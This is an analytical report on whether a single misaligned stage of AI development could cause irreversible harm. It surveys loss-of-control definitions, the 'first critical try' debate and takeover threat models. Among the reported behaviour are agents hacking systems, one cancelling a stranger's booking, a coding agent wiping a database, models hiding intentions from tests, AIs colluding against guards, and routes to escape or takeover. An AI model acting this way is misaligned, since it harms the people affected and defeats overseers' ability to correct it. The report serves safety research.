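# Whether a single misaligned stage of AI development can cause irreversible harm

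## What does it mean for one stage of AI development to cause irreversible harm?

Companies develop artificial intelligence in generations. A firm such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google trains a model, tests it, deploys it, and then builds a more capable one, increasingly with the help of the existing model. Sometimes a model pursues goals or takes actions that its developers never intended, and researchers call such a model misaligned. Developers usually respond by finding the fault, fixing it and releasing a better version. AI safety researchers disagree about whether a single misaligned generation could one day make this approach fail by causing harm that nobody could repair.

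Much of the disagreement comes from people defining the terms differently. Some use "irreversible harm" to mean human extinction, while others use it to mean a stolen file that will circulate forever. "Loss of control" has at least half a dozen published definitions. Both terms therefore need defining before the arguments can start.

### From raw data to the next model

The largest and most capable current AI models are called frontier models. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a review of the evidence that more than 100 experts helped produce, divides their development into six steps. Developers first collect and clean data, much of it from the internet. In pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a web of simple calculating units, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the connections between units (the "weights") whenever the network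 makes a mistake. This takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves by giving it examples to imitate, rewarding the outputs they want and penalising the ones they don't. They test the model between rounds of post-training until it meets their specifications.

The remaining steps turn the model into something people can use. Developers connect it to other software, such as filters, a chat window or tools for browsing the web and running code. With enough tools, it becomes an agent, a system that carries out multi-step tasks without a person directing each step. Developers then deploy the system, and afterwards they monitor and update it.

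Deployment can be external, to customers or the public, or internal, for the company's own use. Internal deployment matters more here than its low profile suggests. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a study from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes companies whose most capable agents work in-house on AI research itself. These agents write most of the research code, generate and filter training data, and supply the reward signal in post-training. As of November 2026, Anthropic's model Claude wrote more than 90% of the code added to the company's codebase. Claude also "led" 26% of research and development work there in August, up from under 1% in February. Leading means completing most of a task from a general request while people supervise and approve. People still make the largest decisions, such as whether to begin a costly training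 run or release a model.

A *stage* is one generation of AI models together with the period in which a company trains it, deploys it and uses it to build the next. Stages overlap, since an older model may still be serving customers while its successor is in training and a third generation is being planned. A stage is still a sensible unit because copies of one model share the same weights, so a fault in the weights is present in every copy. That could be many copies, given that Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August 2026.

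### Misalignment, misuse and malfunction

This year an Australian man reportedly used an AI agent to get into a heavily booked Pilates class. The agent hacked the gym's booking system, booked further ahead than the rules allowed, and cancelled another customer's reservation to move the man up the waiting list. Anadolu asked John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, about the case in *As AI agents act in unexpected ways, is ‘rogue AI’ really here?*. He sees such incidents as examples of an alignment problem, in which the system successfully pursues its objective in a way its operator did not intend.

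If the man had told the agent to break into the booking system, that would be misuse, since the harmful intention would be his. If the agent had misread the timetable and booked him into the wrong class, that would be an ordinary malfunction. A better model misreads fewer timetables, but if it will do anything to get its user into the class, it is also better at breaking into booking systems. A United Nations panel of scientists drew this contrast in a September 2026 brief, which Common Dreams quoted in *After OpenAI Cyberattack, UN Panel Warns Current Guardrails Are 'Unraveling'*. The panel said that better planning and problem-solving does not cure misalignment and "can instead strengthen the unwanted behavior".

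Researchers do not always separate these categories. Bengio and colleagues sort the risks of AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks, and they place loss of control under malfunctions. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, an earlier study from Apollo Research, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025) distinguish misalignment from "pure malfunctions", which they argue might still cause a disaster even if the alignment problem were solved. Their distinction is more useful here because a catastrophe that began with a simple bug would not have been caused by a misaligned stage.

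Bengio and colleagues describe two ways a model can come to have goals that nobody chose. First, developers may reward an imperfect stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that they were right without making them right more often. Second, a model may learn the wrong goal even when its training is good. Researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

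Misalignment does not cause harm by itself. Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, point out that alignment and control are related but separate. A model that robustly pursues what its developers intend will stay controllable, but developers may also keep control of a misaligned model if their safety measures are good enough. An argument that a model will cause a catastrophe because it has bad goals must therefore also show that those measures would fail.

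### What people cannot undo

Harm is irreversible when people can no longer undo it or compensate for it. Whether a given harm meets that test often depends on the victim as much as on the act. Stix and colleagues mention a coding system that wiped an entire production database despite an explicit instruction to change nothing. A company with a good backup could recover from this within hours, but one without a backup would lose the records permanently.

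Deaths and physical destruction are the clearest examples of irreversible harm, though some destruction, such as the loss of a power station, can be repaired at a cost. The scenarios that worry researchers most, such as engineered pandemics and large wars, would kill so many people that compensation would be meaningless.

Releasing information or software is irreversible for another reason, because copies are so easy to make. Casper and Mindermann (2026) write in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* that model risks spread "irreversibly once weights are released". Anyone who has downloaded the weights can keep them and can fairly easily remove the safeguards. A published secret cannot be taken back either. The same would be true of a misaligned model that had copied itself to computers its developers did not know about, because they could never be sure they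 had deleted every copy.

Power gained through AI can also be hard to take back, even if nobody dies and nothing is destroyed. In an interview with Transformer, Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the *International AI Safety Report*, complained that people give too little attention to the use of AI to preserve monopolies or to help politicians tighten their hold on power against opponents. According to Pistillo and colleagues, AI companies expect that an early lead could become lasting once models help build their own successors. An AI system might also hold such power. It has a *decisive strategic advantage* if it is in a position where it would succeed if it tried to disempower humanity. This kind of irreversibility is a matter of degree, since monopolies and dictatorships have ended before, some after decades.

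The remaining kind of irreversible harm is losing the means of correction, which include working monitoring, staff who understand what the systems are doing, and the authority and technical ability to stop them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* includes this in its definition of loss of control, under which an operator can no longer "prevent, constrain, or revert" unwanted outcomes. Casper and Mindermann see an early form of the problem in companies that use AI to oversee AI, because the human operators may struggle to verify the oversight. Such a loss may do no visible damage at first, but it makes later harms permanent when people could otherwise have repaired them. This is a reason to treat it as the gravest of the four kinds after mass death.

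The serious dispute is about harm on the scale of a society or of humanity, and about losing the ability to correct course. Taken literally, the definition also covers a single death, which makes the question trivial because a misaligned system could certainly cause one.

### Three degrees of loss of control

*Loss of control* is a situation in which people cannot direct, stop or correct an AI system. Published definitions differ mainly in how severe the situation must be. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), requires only that people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI has similar wording, and Stix and colleagues observe that a model that cheats on a test would arguably meet the code's definition. Bengio and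 colleagues require much more. One or more systems must operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control must be "either extremely costly or impossible".

Stix and colleagues tried to clarify what researchers mean by loss of control. They reviewed 130 works and found 40 loss-of-control scenarios, only 12 of which were concrete enough to estimate the economic damage. They then rated each of the 12 by its severity (how many people it affects, and how badly) and its persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), and used the results to define three degrees of loss of control.

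| Degree | What happens | Can people contain it? | Loss of control for Bengio and colleagues? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience | Yes, with relative ease | No |
| Bounded | Great damage or suffering | Yes, but with difficulty and perhaps at great cost | Only where regaining control is extremely costly |
| Strict | Maximally severe and permanent events, such as human extinction | No | Yes |

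The line between deviation and bounded loss of control lies at about $1.4 billion of damage, a figure adapted from a threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies adopted in 2011 for cyberattacks of national importance. To fit everything on one chart the study converts dollars into points:

score = 100 × log₁₀(dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴)

The top of the scale, 100, corresponds to $550 trillion in damage. The $1.4 billion line scores 62, and the least damaging of the 12 scenarios, at $30 billion, scores about 71. All 12 are therefore above the line, and none is a mere deviation. The scale compresses large differences, since the 38 points between the line and the top span a factor of nearly 400,000 in damage.

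The taxonomy has gaps that matter for irreversibility. Lacking better data, Stix and colleagues used the same dollar estimate for severity and persistence, so readers cannot distinguish a huge but brief disaster from a smaller, longer one on the chart. They also excluded human disempowerment as too uncertain, which removes most cases of lost power and lost correction. This report therefore uses *strict* slightly more broadly from here on, to mean any loss of control that people cannot contain, with or without extinction. Finally, Stix and colleagues define persistence in terms of stopping a harm, which they compare to interrupting a cascade of falling dominoes, and this does not cover undoing the harm by standing the fallen ones back up.

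Harm can be irreversible even if the loss of control that caused it is temporary. For example, if an AI system started an epidemic and health authorities contained it after a year, the deaths would still be permanent.

People describe the events of 2026, when AI agents under test at several companies broke into outside systems, just as loosely. Their different terms make them seem to disagree about the facts more than they do. Pistillo and colleagues call these the first real-world incidents of bounded loss of control. The Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell spoke in November of "significant loss of control events", as the Hindustan Times reported in *‘Significant loss of control’: Stuart Russell’s warning about AI agents rings true*. Thickstun warned against treating every such incident as evidence of "rogue AI". The incidents would hardly count as loss of control under Bengio and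 colleagues' definition, because the companies regained control without extreme cost.

### Four conditions

The claim that a single misaligned stage can cause irreversible harm amounts to four conditions, all of which have to hold:

1. The stage is misaligned.
2. Its systems are able to do lasting damage, given their abilities and the access that people have allowed them.
3. They act on this ability, or pass their fault on to later models.
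4. Nobody corrects the fault in time.

Bengio, who also co-chairs the UN panel, gives a shorter list: a misaligned goal, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it. His colleagues on the *International AI Safety Report* list nearly the same three conditions, and break the environment down into how critical the surrounding systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. These lists describe how humans could lose control at a given moment. A stage lasts for months and produces successors, so the longer list adds inheritance and the human response.

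The third condition includes an "or" because misalignment can be inherited. A misaligned model that did nothing else alarming while in use could still matter a great deal if it influenced the training of its successor or sabotaged the tests that would have exposed the successor's faults. Pistillo and colleagues use the term *misalignment cycle* for the resulting sequence, in which each misaligned generation makes the next one misaligned and more capable.

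Whether people stop an AI agent in time depends on what it could have done before they stopped it, and on whether anyone could have reversed that. In one incident that OpenAI disclosed, the company's monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later. The company stopped the run two and a half hours after that.

Because all four conditions are necessary, the probability of the harm is a product:

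P(harm) = P(1) × P(2 given 1) × P(3 given 1 and 2) × P(4 given 1, 2 and 3)

If each of the four factors is one half, a figure chosen only for illustration, the product is one sixteenth, or about 6%. This is the optimist's argument: a chain of several uncertain steps is improbable, and a safeguard that reliably prevents any one of them is enough. But each factor is a probability given the earlier steps. The skill that lets a system do lasting damage may also help it hide its intentions and outlast attempts to stop it, which would make the later conditions likelier when the second holds. If the first factor stays at one half and the other three rise to 0.9, the product is 36%. Multiplying the four as if they were unrelated will therefore probably underestimate the danger.

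### Enough by itself, or decisive?

The claim that a single stage can cause irreversible harm has a strong reading and a weak one, and an argument for one may not support the other.

On the strong reading, one misaligned stage is enough to cause irreversible harm, even if every earlier and later generation is well aligned and the people in charge are reasonably competent. This reading still assumes that somebody built the system, powered it and connected it to something, but it doesn't require a second misaligned stage or unusual negligence. Correction has to fail because the system is too fast, too well hidden or too powerful for reasonably diligent people to catch.

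The weak reading requires only that one stage be decisive, meaning that the harm would not have happened without its misalignment. Other factors may have been just as necessary. Suppose a model corrupts its successor's training data, a company skips a round of tests to keep a launch date, and a regulator lacks the staff to notice. Two generations later, a descendant of the first model causes irreversible harm. The original stage was decisive because an aligned model in its place would have prevented the harm, but its misalignment was far from enough on its own.

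More than one cause can be decisive in this sense. In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) object that the UN panel treated the break-in by OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, primarily as a failure of alignment rather than of corporate oversight. This is a real objection to the strong reading, because if competent oversight would have prevented the harm, the misaligned stage was not sufficient to cause it. The objection has much less force against the weak reading, because the break-in could have needed both a misaligned model and a careless company.

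## Must some stage go right the first time?

A single misaligned stage can be enough for irreversible harm only if the usual method of fixing faults as they appear stops working at some point in AI development. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has made the best-known argument that it will. He wrote in *AGI Ruin* (2022) that people must get alignment right on the "first critical try", meaning the first attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt. He did not call any of the difficulties impossible to solve with a century and unlimited retries, but he doesn't expect people to get any retries.

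Several of his critics agree that such a try is probably coming. They disagree with him about how much people can learn before it arrives, and some doubt that a single AI system will make it critical.

### Learning from failures that people survive

Yudkowsky (2026), in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, defends the argument at length. ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person.) Without its examples, it has five steps:

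1. At some point the AI in the world will be capable enough to kill everyone if it turns against people.
2. If it does turn against them, nobody will remain to learn from the mistake.
3. Everything that people learn from failed experiments they must therefore learn earlier, from AI that could not have killed them.
4. Those earlier experiments differ from the situation that matters. By then the AI is more capable and has more options, and if it reasons correctly it knows that it could win.
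5. A theory of how to survive dangerous AI therefore has to carry over from safe conditions to lethal ones, and it has to do so the first time.

Choosing someone to look after a fortune presents the same difficulty. Lending a person ten dollars reveals little about what they would do with a billion, because even to a thief, ten dollars isn't worth stealing.

This makes AI harder to test than most machines, since a rocket engine, for example, has no way to detect that it is being tested. In the discussion under the essay, Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, asks readers to imagine a space capsule whose software contains a "test" switch that is on in every trial and off only when astronauts are aboard. The switch affects much of what the software does, and no engineer can read the code. An AI that recognises when people are evaluating it has something like this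 switch. Kokotajlo adds that even an AI that isn't hiding anything may change once it is working among a huge number of copies of itself and encountering ideas that never came up in testing.

The argument does not require AI to improve in a sudden leap, although many readers assume it does. Yudkowsky made this point in a comment on *A non-review of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, a critical essay about the book he wrote with MIRI's president, Nate Soares. He calls the period when people can learn from their failures "Before" and the period when failure kills them "After". Even if AI moves smoothly from one to the other, people still have to apply what they learned Before to what happens After. A reader of *Irretrievability* compared this to the fear that a nuclear bomb might ignite the atmosphere. Testing a bomb a tenth of the size, and then one a fifth of the size, doesn't help unless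 people can learn something about the large explosion from the small ones.

### Two space probes and a line of forts

Yudkowsky illustrates the argument with three historical failures. One was the loss of NASA's Viking 1 lander, which had worked on Mars for six years when its battery began to degrade. Its designers had built it to accept new software by radio so that it could be repaired from a distance. On 11 November 1982, engineers sent an update meant to make the battery last longer. The update accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive anything, including a correction, and NASA never regained contact.

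AI companies likewise expect to repair a faulty model by retraining it, restricting it or switching it off. Viking shows that the means of repair can also break, and that a fault there is permanent. The comparison understates the problem in one way, because a misaligned AI might try to keep its engineers out, which the lander did not. It also overstates the problem, because Viking broke down after six years of useful work and so is a poor example of a project that failed at the first attempt.

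The Mars Observer probe is a better example. NASA launched it in September 1992 at a cost of $813 million and lost contact after 330 days, three days before it was to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapour leaked past a valve, collected in the feed lines during the weightless flight, and exploded when the engine restarted. Engineers can test a probe in a vacuum chamber or a centrifuge, but they cannot reproduce eleven months of weightlessness on the ground. NASA also understood the relevant physics almost perfectly, far better than anyone understands the inside of a language model. NASA could still send other probes after the loss, and Yudkowsky grants that the mission was a single try only for the people who had staked part of their careers on it.

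His third case is the Maginot Line, the forts that France began building along its borders in 1929. French commanders left the Ardennes forest lightly defended because they thought an army would need at least three days, and more probably a week, to get through it, leaving time to bring up troops. In May 1940 the Germans came through too fast for that, and France fell. The French had learned real lessons from the First World War, but they did not carry over to the Second. The invasion was gradual in the sense that one battalion followed another, yet France had no chance to rebuild its defences between them.

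This is the most disputed of the three examples. One reader, citing military historians, objected that the forts worked as intended. The French wanted to push the fighting into Belgium and decide the war in one great battle there, and they got that battle but lost it. Another pointed out that Germany also had only one try, and its plan worked. In a war, each side only has to blunder less than the other, so having a single try does not by itself make failure likely. France also had allies, who liberated it four years later, whereas humanity would have no allies to rescue it if it lost to its own machines.

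A reader with an interest in control engineering suggested that in all three cases things went wrong faster than anyone could correct them. Viking's engineers lost their only channel for corrections, no sensor on Mars Observer detected the vapour, and the French overestimated their own speed while underestimating the Germans'. On this view, people need to find out how quickly an AI system could go wrong compared with how quickly they would notice and respond, which they can't learn by counting tries.

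Three failures cannot show how often first attempts fail. *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* objects that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but leaves out the reactors that worked and the spacecraft that returned safely. It concedes that this omission would be fair if there were a threshold beyond which one failure ends everything, but says our experience with AI so far shows no sign of one. That experience is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the threshold exists, anyone able to report their experience has not yet crossed it.

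A former aerospace engineer in the discussion of *Irretrievability* said that roughly half of the cubesats (cheap miniature satellites) launched up to about 2009 never made contact or fell silent within days. The figure later dropped to about a fifth. The engineer thinks this was mostly because people could build on earlier attempts, as a few serious companies launched many identical satellites and newcomers could buy parts that had already flown.

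### Almost anything can be a critical try

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working at the funder Open Philanthropy, begins *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024) by pointing out that many ordinary actions count as critical tries. Drinking from a new bottle of water is one, because the water might contain a deadly poison and the drinker would not live to learn from the mistake. Another is a small science experiment near a supervolcano, if it could somehow set off an eruption that killed everyone. Neither is worth worrying about, because disaster is so unlikely. An action can therefore be a critical try without being dangerous, since the danger depends on the chance of failure.

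People sometimes get difficult things right the first time, and Carlsmith gives the Moon landing as an example. NASA managed it by practising in less dangerous conditions that were similar enough to the real ones for the lessons to carry over. Carlsmith thinks the core of the worry about AI is that people cannot practise this way with AI, which is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

A commenter on *Irretrievability* asked whether "one-shot" means anything here, given that every extinction is irreversible. Another replied that a critical try differs from a deadline. An approaching asteroid only sets a deadline, and people might have time for two missions against it, or one, or none. Launching a superintelligence is a critical try because the superintelligence could stop its makers from trying again.

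Developers may not know when they are making such a try. Carlsmith notes that an AI's chance of taking over, if it tried, might rise gradually from one model to the next, with no particular moment at which success becomes certain. He also distinguishes what people know from what is true. If the evidence left a 10% chance that the volcano experiment would kill everyone, going ahead would be reckless, even though the experiment might in fact be safe however anyone carried it out. Similarly, the way companies train AI may turn out not to produce misaligned goals by default, in which case a company could pass its critical try without having solved anything.

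### Four kinds of decisive strategic advantage

Carlsmith makes the idea more precise by tying the first critical try to the first time, if there is one, that AIs hold a decisive strategic advantage. From then on, people rely on the AIs not wanting to disempower humanity. He describes four versions of this situation.

| Kind of advantage | Who could disempower humanity? | What does disaster require? | Can people avoid the position? |
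|---|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent, with no help from other AIs | That agent tries | Yes, if the rest of the world stays strong enough compared with each AI |
| Coordination | A group of agents that are able to work together | They all try, and they coordinate | With more difficulty, by relying less on AIs as guards or keeping them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | A set of agents that seek power within a short period, each for itself | They all do so at nearly the same time | With the most difficulty, because preventing coordination is not enough |
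| Long-term correlation | A set of agents that seek power over a long period, each for itself | They all do so before people can correct the earlier cases | More easily than the short-term kind, because people have longer to respond |

Only the unilateral kind fits the familiar picture of one AI taking over the world by itself. Carlsmith thinks people should try to keep any AI from ever getting into that position. To do so, they would have to spread power widely, including power that runs through AI, and keep improving their defences. This would be hard if one AI could copy or improve itself very quickly, or if it started far enough ahead of the rest.

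Success at this would probably create the second kind of advantage. A company may need a superintelligent defender to stop a superintelligent hacker, and another AI to check the work of an AI it doesn't understand. No single system could then take over, but the AIs doing the guarding and the AIs being guarded might do so together. Carlsmith considers this hard to avoid if companies keep building more capable agents. He suggests giving some of the guarding to AI that does not act as an agent, to tools whose workings people can verify, and to people. Preventing the agents from communicating privately would also help, though he doubts it would hold back highly superintelligent ones for long.

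Yudkowsky expects such agents to bargain with one another and reach a deal that leaves people out. He also says that setting AIs to watch each other does not remove the critical try, because if the arrangement fails, nobody gets to set up a better one. He compares it to putting wings on an aeroplane, which keep it in the air without making it weightless. He is right that the arrangement would have to work the first time, but this does not show that it would fail. The case that it would fail depends on his claim about bargaining, which is a prediction about minds that do not exist yet.

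The correlated kinds of takeover don't require the AIs to agree to act together. One agent might escape from a laboratory and copy itself onto servers in one country, and later another might do the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. All the agents are very unlikely to act at the same moment by chance, but Carlsmith points out that a war or a natural disaster could make a grab for power more attractive to all of them at once. A visible rebellion by one agent could have the same effect, if the others wanted a share of what it gained or feared that its defeat would leave them worse off.

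It is unclear which of these positions a single misaligned stage would occupy. Carlsmith treats copies of a model as one agent if they share the same goals for the world, and as many agents if each cares about what happens to its own copy. A company running 30,000 copies of a misaligned model might therefore face one opponent or 30,000, depending on the model's goals. He also counts later models as part of the same agent if an earlier one trained them to have its goals, so one agent could outlast the stage that produced it. Even copies that do not cooperate have the same weights, so they are more likely than unrelated systems to all respond to an opportunity in the same way.

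If the group includes models from several companies, each misaligned for its own reasons, no single stage is enough to cause the disaster. A stage could still be decisive if the attempt would have failed without its models.

### Do people learn enough beforehand?

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied to *AGI Ruin* in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (Christiano, 2022). He accepts that people must get alignment right on the first critical try, but he objects that Yudkowsky goes from there to claiming that nobody can learn anything from experiments and failures beforehand. He says researchers can build small models of the ways alignment fails and try to meet standards for understanding a model's workings that nobody has met yet. He expects them to learn a lot from this kind of trial and error.

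Christiano is more worried about whether companies will use what researchers learn. In most industries a product that doesn't work doesn't sell, so its makers have to fix it. But companies can probably build valuable AI products without solving alignment, and nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He concludes that critical tries make the institutional problem "vastly harder" but have a much smaller effect on the scientific one.

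He also argues that developers don't face a single large jump from safe to dangerous AI, because they keep training their systems as the systems gradually improve. *Reevaluating AGI Ruin in 2026* argues that developers need methods that carry over from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.4, then from GPT-5.4 to GPT-5.5, and so on, and that the methods that aligned GPT-3 don't have to work on GPT-5.4. A critic replied that this describes current models well enough but would be dangerous against a capable opponent. After each increase in the AI's intelligence, developers would be relying on it to do nothing drastic until they had updated their defences.

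Which of them is right depends partly on how patient a misaligned AI would be. If its chance of success rises slowly over several generations, an AI willing to gamble on a 5% chance will probably reveal itself early, and developers will learn from the attempt. They will learn very little from an AI that waits for a 95% chance. Christiano argues that training works against AIs that wait and hide their abilities, because developers reward impressive work. That is a good reason to expect AIs to show their abilities, but a weaker reason to expect them to show their intentions, since an AI can do impressive work whatever it wants.

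Sam Marks, now a researcher at Anthropic, made a milder version of Christiano's complaint in 2022, writing that talk of a first critical try plays down the importance of trial and error on non-critical tries. When *Irretrievability* came out, its readers argued over whether these earlier remarks had misrepresented Yudkowsky. His defenders said that he had never denied that people learn from earlier AI. He doubts that they learn *enough*, and showing that they learn something does not settle that doubt.

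Marks replied that at each level of AI capability there is some probability of a catastrophe that people cannot recover from, and he is happy to call these moments critical tries. But he thinks the probability depends heavily on what people do beforehand with weaker AI. They can study how to align and control it, make the world harder to attack, and get it to do useful research. The value of this work depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how closely those systems resemble the stronger ones. He complains that Yudkowsky keeps explaining how such preparation might fail and seldom engages with the best reasons to expect it to work.

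Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety group Redwood Research reached much the same conclusion, that the disagreement is quantitative. Both sides accept that there will be critical tries and that people can learn something about them from earlier systems. They disagree about how much of this will carry over, and as Greenblatt says, *Irretrievability* contains no argument that could settle the question.

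The record so far doesn't settle whether some stage must go right the first time. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, told Transformer for its article *No, alignment isn’t solved* that researchers were still working "on easy mode" because their models were not really superhuman. His colleague Evan Hubinger agreed that the crucial problem will be overseeing systems smarter than people, and that nobody has seen how well current methods would work on it. On Marks's view, success with today's models is some evidence about future ones, because they may be similar. It is much weaker evidence if the difficulty begins when an AI can outwit the people checking it.

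### More than one critical try

Several people in this debate expect a series of dangerous moments, rather than the single one that "the first critical try" suggests. Kokotajlo thinks that once AI does most AI research, each generation will build and test the next, and people will matter less and less. One well-aligned generation would not be enough, because the next could still go wrong. The series would end when a generation found a way to align its successors that kept working, but he doubts that the first generation able to deceive its makers would be clever enough to find one.

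If tries 1 to n have probabilities of failure p₁ to pₙ, and the results are independent, the probability that at least one of them fails is

P(failure) = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

Kokotajlo would put the chance of failing a single critical try at about a third if the only problems were the need to get it right the first time and people's usual optimism about their own projects. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure is 56% over two tries and 70% over three. But a series of critical tries is alarming only if the individual tries are. If each try had a 1% chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure in ten tries would be less than 10%.

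The tries are unlikely to be independent. If companies use the same methods each time, and those methods either work or don't, then success on the first try makes success on the second more likely, and the overall risk stays closer to that of a single try. The risk would also fall if each generation helped align the next, and rise if the problem got harder faster than the methods improved.

Kokotajlo puts the overall chance of failure at 80% or 90% if companies keep racing one another with their current plans, which is much higher than the arithmetic gives. Most of the increase comes from the race, along with secrecy and a poor understanding of how AI works. He admits he has no good quantitative way to estimate the figure, so it is best read as his considered judgement. He puts the chance of an actual catastrophe lower, because governments might agree on rules that slow the race.

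He also suggests two ways to make the tries less dangerous. Developers can make a try less of a first try by testing the AI in conditions very close to the real ones, if it cannot tell the difference. They can make it less critical by adding layers of monitoring and other safeguards, so that a mistake does not lead to a takeover. Tools for reading an AI's intentions from its internal workings might also make a try less critical by exposing a failure before it became irreversible.

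People also disagree about what counts as a try. Greenblatt mentions three candidates for the first critical try: the whole project of handing AI safety research over to AIs, the first point at which AIs could take over if they all conspired, and the superintelligence that those AIs eventually build. Yudkowsky prefers to count broadly. A shoe company gets many chances to design a good shoe but usually only one chance to survive as a business, and all of France's precautions before 1940 added up to a single attempt at defending the country. Counted this way, the many recoverable failures, including the break-ins by AI agents in 2026, are part of one large try that is still under way.

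### Failing at the last step of an easy problem

A critical try could go wrong even if alignment is fairly easy, though much of this debate assumes it is hard. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Hubinger discusses a scale of difficulty on which alignment might be like building a steam engine, like the Apollo program, or harder still. If developers only have to train away easily detected bad behaviour, he puts the problem at the steam-engine end and expects them to solve it. But he thinks alignment may well be as hard as Apollo.

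The history of steam shows that experience with an earlier technology can fail to reveal what a later one needs. When Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built a steam-powered vehicle in 1769, he could draw on decades of work on steam pumps, which Thomas Savery had first patented in 1698. But pumps stand still and do not need brakes, so nobody had learned from them to fit brakes. Cugnot left them out and is said to have driven into a wall. He could add brakes afterwards, but if he had not had that chance, it would not have mattered how simple they were to build.

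Suppose an AI company has a model that is almost capable of taking over. The company finds out how the model is misaligned, fixes it, and scales up to a much more capable successor. The same methods fail on the successor, for a reason the company could fix with a few weeks of work. But the successor is clever enough to pass the tests that exposed the earlier model's misalignment, so the company doesn't find the problem in time. Alternatively, the company might know exactly what to fix but skip the work because a competitor is close behind.

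The first version of the story depends on the successor getting past its developers before they notice anything. If they catch the fault in time, they have the few weeks they need to fix it, and the problem stays easy. In the second version, the company fails as much as the model does. In both versions, the difficulty of the underlying science is a poor guide to the risk, because an easy fix doesn't help people who have no chance to apply it.

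### What the argument leaves open

If people ever build AI that could defeat them, some system or group of systems will be the first that could, and every lesson about how to handle it will come from weaker ones. This part of Yudkowsky's argument is hard to dispute, and Christiano, Carlsmith and Marks do not really dispute it. But it is nearly true by definition, and the critical try never comes if nobody builds such AI or if defences always keep pace with it.

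The argument also leaves the probability open. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions that the book does not settle: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman system. People who agree about critical tries can still answer all three very differently.

Yudkowsky argues from the structure of the problem to near-certain failure by comparing AI researchers with engineers in older fields. A good aerospace engineer, he says, succeeds partly by refusing projects that are beyond current science. The engineer would refuse to build a contagious virus that stops people from ageing, for example, because nobody has a good enough theory of what such a virus would look like. He thinks researchers understand the inside of a language model far less well than biologists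 understand ageing, and that wise people would not try to build a superintelligence with anything like current methods. His case for pessimism depends most on this claim about how little researchers currently understand. The claim could become less true as they learn more, but the structure of the problem will stay the same.

The case against Yudkowsky is also incomplete. Christiano and Marks give good reasons to think that earlier systems can teach people something useful, but neither shows that these lessons will be enough, which is a high standard when the harm from falling short is permanent. Evidence that would help both sides is hard but not impossible to get. Researchers could record how often a method that fixed a fault in one generation of models also worked unchanged on the next, and whether this success rate fell as models got better at recognising tests. A steady rate would support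 Marks, and a falling one would support Yudkowsky.

Another commenter asked whether an AI attempting a takeover would also have to succeed on its first try, in which case it might well fail. One reply was that a superintelligence would be so far ahead of people that this would hardly matter, as when an adult plays a single game of chess against a baby. But the first AI to attempt a takeover may be much less capable than a superintelligence, and it would have no experience of how people react. If people catch the attempt, they can study it and strengthen their defences. If they don't notice it, the AI can try something else, perhaps many times, while a single failure to stop it would still be enough for people to lose.

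## How could one misaligned system do permanent damage directly?

A misaligned model might do lasting harm through the models it helps build, or it might act directly. In September 2026, researchers at Anthropic publicly acknowledged that AI might kill off humanity within a decade. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reported that experts generally worry about two paths to such a catastrophe, in which people either use extremely powerful AI as a weapon or lose control of it. Only the second path requires misalignment, although the same weapons could be used in both.

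A system that people no longer control could do permanent damage in four main ways. It could survive on computers that its developers can't reach, damage infrastructure, use weapons that kill on a mass scale, or take political or military power. Surviving out of reach does little harm in itself, and matters mostly because it gives the system time to try the other three.

### Breaking a disaster into steps

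Accounts of AI catastrophe often skip the steps between a very capable AI and the death of a population. Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, tries to describe those steps. Each of Chin's pathway models has a hazard, an event that releases it, and a consequence. For a biological attack, the hazard is an AI tool that can help with biological design, the event is the release of a biological agent, and the consequence is mass injury and death. For a cyberattack, the hazard is an AI model that can hack, and the consequence might be broken infrastructure or an international conflict.

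In both of these models, a malicious person directs the attack. If a misaligned AI directs it instead, checking customers' identities no longer helps, because there is no malicious customer to find. But the AI would need people or robots to do the physical work of a biological attack. It might need neither for a cyberattack, which Chin notes AI agents could in theory carry out with no human involvement.

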